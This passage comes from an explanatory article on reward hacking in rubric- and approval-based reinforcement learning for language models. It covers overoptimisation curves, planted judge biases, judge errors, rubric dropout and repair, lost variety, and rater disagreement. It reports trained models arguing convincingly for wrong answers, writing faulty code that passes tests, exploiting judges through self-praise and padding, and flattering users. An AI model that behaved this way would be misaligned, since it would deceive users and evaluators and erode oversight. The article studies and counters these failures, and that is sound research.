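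approval = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct (p = 50%) and users approve 80% of the correct ones (t = 80%). If the share of incorrect answers they approve (f) rises from 40% to 65%, overall approval rises from 60% to 72.5%, even though the model gives no more correct answers than before.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

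These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and their evaluators worked under time limits, so the figures don't carry over to current systems. The evaluators also didn't experience the consequences of the outputs they judged. Someone who used a faulty program for a month would probably find the bug, which supports Silver and Sutton's case for waiting for results.

### What approval measures

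Approval measures how a person responded to an output, given what they knew and how much time they had. For a story read for pleasure, approval is close to true quality for that reader. Ratings can therefore supply the signal that a self-judge lacks in matters of taste, if the developer collects them from more than the few readers who volunteer feedback.

A patient can say whether a medical explanation was clear and kind, but usually not whether the dose was right. Recovery is better evidence, although many patients recover despite bad advice. A founder's enthusiasm for a business plan is even weaker evidence that the company will make money. In such cases even a user's thumbs-up is a prejudgement, because the user gives it before the result is known. To learn the result, a developer has to ask again later, and also check separately for errors the user could not have noticed.

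## Why does the score rise while quality or variety falls?

Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot say goodbye too often, and training on thumbs-up ratings may have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In both cases the proxy reward went up while the responses got worse. Reward models, rubrics and self-judges can fail in the same way, because training reinforces whatever they score highly, including bad responses they overrate.

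### Selecting for mistakes

Suppose a rubric for the story about the bear and the seal has ten criteria. One story meets six of them, and the judge credits it with those six. Another meets five, but the judge wrongly credits it with four more, so it scores 9 and the first story scores 6. If these are the only two responses in a GRPO group, the worse story gets an advantage of +1 and the better one gets −1.

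Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts. With V for the score and Q for true quality,

V = Q + B + ε

The bias B is an error that recurs whenever a response has a certain feature, such as self-praise. The noise ε varies unpredictably. Reward hacking occurs when training raises B while quality Q stays level or falls.

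Noise alone wastes effort but doesn't usually make responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider quality and noise that are independent and normally distributed. Responses that score x points above average are then better than average by

x · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(ε))

If the two variances are equal, responses that score 2 points above average are really 1 point better. Quality therefore keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the noise must produce more extreme values than this model allows, or the judge must be biased. A policy can also learn to exploit a bias, because the same feature earns the same bonus every time.

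The damage depends on how hard the training pushes. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal result of training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(V/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. Suppose 59% of a model's stories are weak and meet four criteria, 40% are good and meet six, and 1% are padded, meeting five but getting credit for nine:

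| β | Weak | Good | Padded | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.0% | 40.0% | 1.0% | 4.85 | 4.81 |
| 2 | 32.8% | 60.4% | 6.8% | 5.55 | 5.28 |
| 1 | 11.7% | 58.8% | 29.5% | 6.65 | 5.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 90.8% | 8.72 | 5.09 |

Stronger training eventually favours the padded stories, just as repeated selection favoured the sentimental ones in the earlier example. The score keeps rising, but true quality peaks and then falls.

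### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring such a curve with human readers would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the readers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the "gold standard". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold-standard model's score.

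The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gain in gold score, R, closely followed two formulas:

picking the best of n responses: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the losses that build up later. With the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

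Larger proxies and more preference data led to better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. At any given distance from the original policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

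The experiment used GPT-3 models, and its gold standard was itself a reward model. It therefore shows how a proxy diverges from the reward model it learned from, which may differ from how it diverges from human taste. But the pattern recurred in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, and that correcting for length didn't remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should train, given the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy.

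### Planting a bias

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that a reward model may develop a strong bias from a slight pattern in its preference data. In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy begins to exploit them.

Wang and colleagues therefore deliberately added biases to the reward. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts and on health prompts, with one bias in each run.

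The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature was probably so rare in that kind of text that the policy seldom came across it. On the instruction-following prompts, exploitation began around step 116 for the favoured words, step 301 for the layout and step 478 for self-praise.

The order matched how strongly each feature was associated with successful responses early in training. The odds of finding the favoured words were 1.09 times as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, compared with 0.53 times for self-praise. The rest of the reward helps a feature spread if it is more common in good responses and hinders it if it is more common in bad ones. A bias toward something loosely tied to quality is therefore likely to take hold early, when it is easy to mistake for progress.

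The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after health training without a planted bias, but fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Yet some of the affected models did as well as before training on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares responses. Wang and colleagues suspect that this evaluator favored the same features the policy had learned to exploit.

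### Scale AI's weak and strong judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens with ordinary judges, which have no planted bias. At Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Some runs used the cheap and widely used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B.

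A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded responses to 300 test prompts per field every 25 steps. It used the same rubrics and had no influence on training. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one check but had not credited at the check before:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

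| Training judge | Agreement with panel (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, almost two-thirds of the criteria the policy newly got credit for had been credited wrongly. Before training, the judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. The two figures have different denominators, but a gap this large is what we would expect if training selected for the judge's errors.

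The rate is a conservative estimate because a credit counts only if all three panel members reject it. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

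The researchers had GPT-5.4 models diagnose all 53,447 wrong credits, which fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. If a criterion asks for the symptoms that need urgent care and where to get it, the judge might accept the symptoms alone.
- In 34.6%, the judge filled in something the response had left unsaid, such as reading a warning about alcohol into general advice to be careful.
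- In 29.4%, the judge matched the topic loosely, for instance by accepting any mention of side effects when the criterion named one specific drug interaction.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A better judge therefore slows this kind of reward hacking but doesn't remove its causes.

### When the rubric leaves something out

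A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still favour the worse response if the rubric doesn't cover that response's flaw. The rubric behind the invented trek through the Swiss Alps, for example, had no criterion for honesty.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this with the medical model trained by the strong judge. The three-model panel preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it didn't. Because the same panel made both comparisons, a weak grader can't explain the reversal.

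On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its responses grew to 2.8 times their original length. In science, the model trained with the strong judge came closer to matching the original but won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

The likely cause is that it is easier to list what a response should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. In these rubrics, criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or whether something is absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether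 a better-balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

The verdicts without a rubric also deserve some scepticism, because the panel had instructions to score relevance and conciseness separately and to pay special attention to false claims. Long responses tend to do worse on all three. Patients might value completeness more. Still, the loss of accuracy would matter to any reader, and all three panel members agreed on the direction of every change.

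HealthBench can't answer the question, because about three-quarters of the weight in its own rubrics rewards responses for including something. It revealed the weak judge's errors, but the model that scored highest on it was one that the panel, judging freely, liked less than the original model. The same doubt applies to the HealthBench gains that other studies report from rubric training.

### Stopping in time

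If quality peaks and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak. The training reward doesn't show where the peak is, because the weak judge's scores were still rising when training ended. Regular checks by a panel would find it but are expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its instructions. It then calculates how probable each response is with the rubric and without it:

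gap = average of [log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, rubric)]

The gap is an average over tokens. If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5 = −0.22. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the highest training reward. By this measure, better timing helped only slightly.

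The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it helps when the judge is weak but not when the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though by then the panel judging without a rubric preferred the original model.

In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 when its instructions included the medical rubric, higher than any trained model scored without the rubric. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria when given them, so it is unclear whether training on rubrics is worthwhile in such cases. Training is still needed where nobody will write a rubric for each user's question.

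### Hiding some of the criteria

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at every step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 points and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always either 0 or 4, while the second is between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore produces a noisier signal than an all-round improvement, so the model may learn such tricks more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it explains their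 results.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The table gives Claude's scores:

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% hidden | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

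Hiding criteria, or dropout, reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a much better model than training with dropout to step 600. Dropout is most useful when a developer doesn't know where the peak is.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick while the others are hidden. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and it improved Claude's scores further in both fields and at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the responses lowered scores. In medicine, the late average was 27.0%, compared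 with 28.2% for the untouched rubric, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A rubric may also lack an important criterion, and hiding the existing criteria doesn't fix that. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for missing criteria before training begins. One model attacks a rubric by writing a response that meets every criterion but is bad in some important way. For example, if the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city's name, the attacker can answer Paris, place it in Asia, and still get full marks.

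If a separate judge confirms that the fault seriously lowers the response's quality, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer agrees that the other criteria are intact. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

On nine sets of response pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals. Both parts of the attack contributed, with accuracy falling to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to make them bad. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria.

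Policies trained on the repaired rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. The lead held after corrections for length and style, which the paper calls indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Unlike the Scale AI studies, the paper didn't track quality during training.

The method can find only faults that its quality judge can detect. A model that has learned where Paris is can confirm the attack in the example. An attacker could write a tedious bear-and-seal story that meets every criterion, but a judge that scores such stories highly would reject the attack and leave the rubric unchanged.

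### Why training narrows the range of responses

A policy can lose variety even if its judge makes no mistakes. The average reward is highest when the policy always gives the highest-scoring response, so the reward alone does not preserve other good responses. The KL penalty, weighted by β, preserves them only to a degree. Suppose two stories start out equally likely and score 7.1 and 7.0, a difference that may be only noise. Ideal training with β = 0.05 makes the first about 7 times as likely as the second, and with β = 0.02 it becomes about 148 times as likely.

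In the rubric dropout experiments, policies trained on the full rubric eventually filled templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists. On science questions, every response late in training ran to the maximum length. The policy's entropy late in training averaged 0.295 with the full rubric, 0.347 with individual criteria hidden, and 0.356 with blocks of criteria hidden. RcRL also kept more entropy than training on a fixed rubric. Training on majority votes can lead a policy to give the same answer to nearly every question.

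Chance also removes variety when a model trains on its own output. A sample of 100 stories will often miss a kind that makes up 1% of the model's output, and a model trained on that sample may stop writing it. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model that repeatedly trains on m of its own samples drifts toward an entropy of no more than about log m. Mixing in a steady share of varied outside text prevents this. In an experiment with distilgpt2, a very small language model, 10% real text was enough to preserve variety and fluency.

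Human labels can cause the same sharpening as a self-reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a "typicality bias", in which human annotators prefer familiar text to novel text. This bias acts like the B in the formula for a judge's score. Suppose the bonus for familiarity is c · log π_ref(y|x), so that a story scores higher the more likely it was under the original model. Among equally good stories, ideal training then sharpens the distribution by raising each starting probability to the power 1 + c/β.

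Some of the lost variety can be recovered without retraining. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, and attributes this to instruction-following training. The models could describe the even distribution but not sample from it. Verbalized Sampling uses the model's ability to describe a distribution by asking it for, say, five jokes with a probability for each. A program then draws one at random.

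### Do different models write the same thing?

If many developers train on similar data with similar judges, their models may also become more alike. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity with an embedding model, on a scale where responses to unrelated prompts score about 0.1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

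*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) objects that responses to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format. Pairs that express different ideas, such as the metaphors "time is a river" and "time is a thief", typically have similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas, so an effect remains. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these prompts would be.

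Reading the metaphors gives a clearer result than measuring their similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, a language model found a river in 80.5% of the responses, compared with 90.2% of responses from 43 of the models in the original study. People have long compared time to a river, so the models may be imitating them accurately, but a user who asks any of these models for a metaphor about time will very probably get a river.

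Neither study shows that reward training causes the sameness. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible explanations. They also had 25 people rate each response or pair, and found that reward models and language-model judges matched the human ratings less well when the raters disagreed with one another. So the reward is least reliable in matters of taste, where variety is most valuable.

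### What sameness costs

Everyone who asks for the integral of x cos x should get the same answer. Math needs variety only during training, because the model has to try an approach before training can reinforce it. Stories also need variety after training, because even a good story loses value when it resembles others the reader has already seen.

Suppose half of all readers love adventures and the other half love quiet stories. A model that writes only adventures earns the same average reward as one that picks between the two kinds at random, because each story pleases half of readers on average. But if every reader asks for four stories, the first model gives only 50% of readers at least one story they love, while the second gives about 94%. A reward that scores each story separately doesn't measure this difference.

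### Rewarding novelty

A novelty reward adds what separate scores leave out. One simple version is

rᵢ = Vᵢ + γ · (1 − average similarity of response i to the rest of its group)

In the earlier example of semantic voting, three conventional stories had an average similarity of 0.77 to the rest of their group, and a fourth had 0.5. If the judge gives all four 6 points and γ is 1, the conventional stories each get 6.23 and the fourth gets 6.50. Under GRPO, each conventional story then has an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth has +1.73. A reward for agreement would give them the same advantages with opposite signs.

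The weight γ has to be small enough that the bonus doesn't let a bad story beat a good one. If the fourth story is incoherent and scores only 3, it loses when γ is 1 but wins when γ is above about 11. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the bonus only to responses that pass a minimum score, although the judge then has to give passing scores to stories that are strange but good.

Another way to preserve variety is an entropy bonus, long used in reinforcement learning. If training maximizes the average score plus τ times the policy's entropy, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^(V/τ), where V is the response's score. Stories with equal scores are then equally likely, whereas a KL penalty preserves the original model's preference for the more familiar one. But a policy can also raise its entropy by telling one plot in many different ways.

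Similarity scores have the same weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues found that they only modestly predict whether two responses share an idea. They also tried five reworded prompts, such as one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The rewordings raised the measured diversity, and the strongest one cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A policy trained on such a measure could learn to produce responses that sound more varied but don't contain more ideas.

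Using a judge to compare the plots would be a better measure, but it would bring back that judge's biases. The comparison would also need to cover more than one group, because a model can write eight different stories for one prompt, get the full novelty bonus, and then give the next user the same eight.

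## How can anyone tell whether the system has improved?

A measure accurate enough to prove that a model's stories have improved would also make a good training reward. If a developer trains on it, however, a high score becomes weaker evidence of improvement, because training favours the responses that the measure overrates. This is much less of a problem with an answer key, because a wrong integral won't match the key however well it is presented, whereas style can sway a judge of stories.

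Testing can partly avoid this problem by using measures that are too slow and expensive for training. Training needs a score for every response, and R1-Zero produced more than five million responses. A test needs far fewer scores. For RcRL, for example, annotators compared 500 pairs of stories.

### Why a second judge may not settle it

The usual precaution is to test with a judge that had no part in training. Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as V = Q + B + ε, where Q is true quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is noise. The noise averages out over many responses, so the training judge's average score changes by ΔQ + ΔB. If the new judge shares a fraction s of the training judge's bias, its average changes by ΔQ + s·ΔB.

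Suppose the training judge's average rises by 2 points and the new judge's by 1.2:

| Shared bias, s | Change in bias, ΔB | Change in true quality, ΔQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| 0.5 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.75 | +3.2 | −1.2 |

The same two scores could come from a clear improvement or a clear decline. Only evidence from outside both judges, such as readers' verdicts on some of the responses, can show which occurred.

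A test also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between versions of a model. If 20 versions are equally good, and each test score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. A developer who reports that score as an improvement is reporting the effect of chance, even though no model trained on the test.

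### What each test can show

A blind comparison by the intended readers is the most direct test of a story, because stories are written largely to please readers. However, readers can miss faults, such as a wrong dose in a medical explanation. Experts miss fewer, but they are expensive, and a small panel may represent only one school of thought.

Judges from other model families can read thousands of responses cheaply and show that a gain isn't specific to the training judge. Scale AI used a three-model panel for this purpose. But adding judges doesn't necessarily remove their errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the results. A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge.

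Several model judges may also all lack a standard that people share. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts by a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and a second model try to infer the instruction from the labels. They tested about 1,200 concepts and extrapolated the results to larger models. The extrapolation suggested that even larger models would probably fail on some concepts, such as "comic voice", yet people agreed moderately or strongly with one another on 76% of these.

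Grading without a rubric can catch faults that the rubric omits, as it did with Scale AI's medical model. But the grades then depend on the judge's own habits, which can be bad.

Delayed outcomes are the best test of much advice, because they can show that a plan was better or worse than it looked. But they take time to observe and depend partly on luck, and there is no such outcome for a poem.

### How far people agree

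Two people who toss coins to choose between stories will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people picked the more persuasive of two arguments, and any two of them agreed 56% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, κ is 0.06/0.50, or 0.12.

How much raters agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided only whether a response contained one fault described in writing. For *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students in health informatics rated replies to health misinformation. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked two clinically trained annotators to code emotional support from a chatbot. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental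 Health*, had three psychiatrists rate mental-health replies on eight qualities. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people compare short literary excerpts by human writers and AI.

| Question | Raters | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply contain this fault? | Annotators | *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 |
| How good is this health reply? | Doctoral students | *Ask or Answer* | 0.63 to 0.78 |
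| How soothing is this reply? | Clinically trained annotators | Chi and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Does it endorse the user's view of events? | Clinically trained annotators | Chi and colleagues | 0.40 |
| How good is this mental-health reply? | Psychiatrists | Jafari and colleagues | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Which excerpt is better written? | Trained writers | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 0.41 |
| Which excerpt is better written? | General readers | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 0.08 |

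The studies use different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. For each statistic, 1 means perfect agreement between raters and a value near 0 means little agreement.

The psychiatrists' result is the most surprising, because they had similar training, detailed instructions and a 90-minute session to calibrate their ratings. They disagreed most about replies concerning hallucinations, suicide and self-harm. The low figure may partly reflect the replies, since this statistic falls when they are similar in quality. But the disagreement was also systematic. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies 2 out of 5 for being clear about the limits of AI, including 96% of those that a colleague rated 4.

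Interviews showed why the two psychiatrists' ratings differed. The stricter one gave high marks only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives 3, which matches neither standard, and asking more psychiatrists would only show how common each view is.

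### Where experts and lay readers part

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the taste of 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with that of 516 college-educated general readers. The excerpts they judged were at most 450 words long, and each imitated one of 50 well-known authors. Readers didn't know which excerpts an AI had written.

When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. Their odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and values below 1 favour the human excerpts. General readers tended to prefer the AI excerpts, with an odds ratio of 1.82. A developer who recruited only one of these groups would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which group it was.

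The gap narrowed when the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI excerpts for quality, the trained writers about 58% of the time and the general readers about 70%. However, the trained writers also wrote the human excerpts, although none judged their own. Their higher agreement may partly reflect what writing programmes teach.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists other studies with a similar split, two in which average readers favoured AI writing and two in which literary experts favoured human writing. The human writers in these studies also ranged from average writers to Shakespeare, so the readers' expertise can't explain every difference.

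Lay readers can miss when a model giving advice endorses the user's version of events, which matters more than its style. Chi and colleagues studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or seeking advice on Reddit. The model endorsed the user's version more often when told to reply as a close friend, and less often when told to reply as a therapist. Yet 94 American adults rated the two styles about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. By majority vote, they noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both clinically trained annotators had marked.

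Endorsement can be right when someone has treated the user badly, and the study didn't follow users to see how they fared. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Still, the result helps explain how a sycophantic update can do well in a user trial, as GPT-4o's did. Two language-model judges came closer to the annotators' average endorsement rating, with agreement of 0.63 and 0.65, so model judges can sometimes catch what ordinary users miss.

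### How well do judges predict readers' choices?

*LitBench* tests judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories. The winner of each pair had clearly more upvotes even though it was posted later, and the researchers balanced the pairs so that longer stories had no advantage. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Reward models trained on about 44,000 older pairs reached 78%.

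Accuracy dropped on stories written by language models, which are the kind a policy produces. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained reward model ranked them. Crowdworkers preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The reward model is probably even less reliable when it chooses between stories that are closer in its ranking.

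*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses 1,800 pairs of responses in English and Chinese, and removes easier clues by excluding pairs with serious errors or large differences in length. Fourteen language models acting as judges averaged 53.9% accuracy, and four conventional reward models averaged 52.7%. The paper also reports 81.8% for reward models that reason before choosing, but that is one model's score in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the two others of its type scored between 50% and 63%. Two of the conventional models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so the average for conventional models may be inaccurate.

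*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models could pick the best of four stories, a task where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the most accurate existing model, at 66.3%, and a reward model trained for the task reached 75.0%. Existing reward models tended to favour AI-written stories over human-written ones. The benchmark may be biased towards AI judges' preferences, because four language models proposed most of the rankings before people checked them.

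No judge should score 100% on tests like these, because readers disagree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge matched the majority's choice 72% of the time, compared with 56% agreement between individuals. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), the best judge's scores for retold stories correlated at 0.44 with the median human rating, compared with 0.40 for an average annotator. A judge can predict a majority better than one person does because individual quirks cancel out in the majority. But if 65% of readers prefer a story, even a judge that always predicts the majority disagrees with the other 35%.

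There is less evidence on advice. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), 15 people with financial experience agreed with model judges on 78.7% of pairs of personalized financial advice. They judged how the advice read, and the study did not test whether it made money.

A judge's accuracy does not always predict its usefulness in training, as in the Writing-Zero experiment. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that finer rating scales often improved the trained model without consistently making the judge more accurate.

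### Do rubrics make judges harder to fool?

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine judges on 150 samples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Each judge worked once with a rubric and once without. The table shows how often five of them picked the better response:

| Judge | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
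| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 75% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 84% |
| RM-R1 (a reward model) | 47% | 65% |

The nine judges' average accuracy on these 150 samples was 47% without a rubric, which is no better than a coin toss, and 75% with one. With so few samples, a gap of a few points between two judges could be chance, but the gains from rubrics are too large for that.

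But the samples were fixed, so no policy could learn to exploit the judges' remaining weaknesses. In Scale AI's training runs, the policy learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini even though that judge used rubrics throughout. A sound test therefore needs grading both with and without a rubric.

### Whose judgement counts?

Better judges can't resolve a disagreement about what is good. Suppose two equally large groups of readers rate three stories:

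| Story | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Training on the average favours C, which neither group likes best. Pairwise comparisons instead all end in ties, because group 1 prefers A to C and C to B, while group 2 has the reverse order. A reward model trained on these choices would give all three stories the same score, because comparisons record which story a reader prefers but not how strongly. If group 1 grew to 55% of readers, A would win both of its comparisons, although C would still have the highest average.

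One answer is to adopt a single standard, such as the taste of trained editors or a published set of principles. Everyone can then see what the model is supposed to do and test whether it does. But someone has to choose the standard, and the people whose preferences lose out have no say. If the developer sides with group 1, half of the readers get a story they rate 2. Hiring experts doesn't avoid the choice, because experts also disagree, as the psychiatrists did.

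Personal rewards give each reader a separate Q_u. Group 1 gets A, group 2 gets B, and Q_u is 9 for everyone. This suits fiction, but the model has to learn each person's taste from very little feedback. Personal rewards are dangerous for advice, because someone who enjoys agreement will get more of it. The model that learned to encourage simulated users in harmful behaviour was, in effect, trained on personal rewards.

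Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving disagreement by training on the separate ratings instead of their average. A model could then learn that A and B each delight half of the readers, and could offer both or ask which kind of story the user wants. But when the model has to give one reply, it still needs a way to choose between the views. The separate ratings also preserve careless mistakes along with principled differences.

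Some methods do the opposite and leave responses out of the training update when the judges disagree about them. Liu and colleagues got better results on health and science tests this way. This makes sense if disagreement is a sign of error, but if the judges differed as these two groups do, the rule would discard A and B and keep C.

Anyone who claims improvement therefore has to say who benefits. If a model switches from C to A, its stories get 3 points better for group 1 and 4 points worse for group 2.

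### A test that would support the claim

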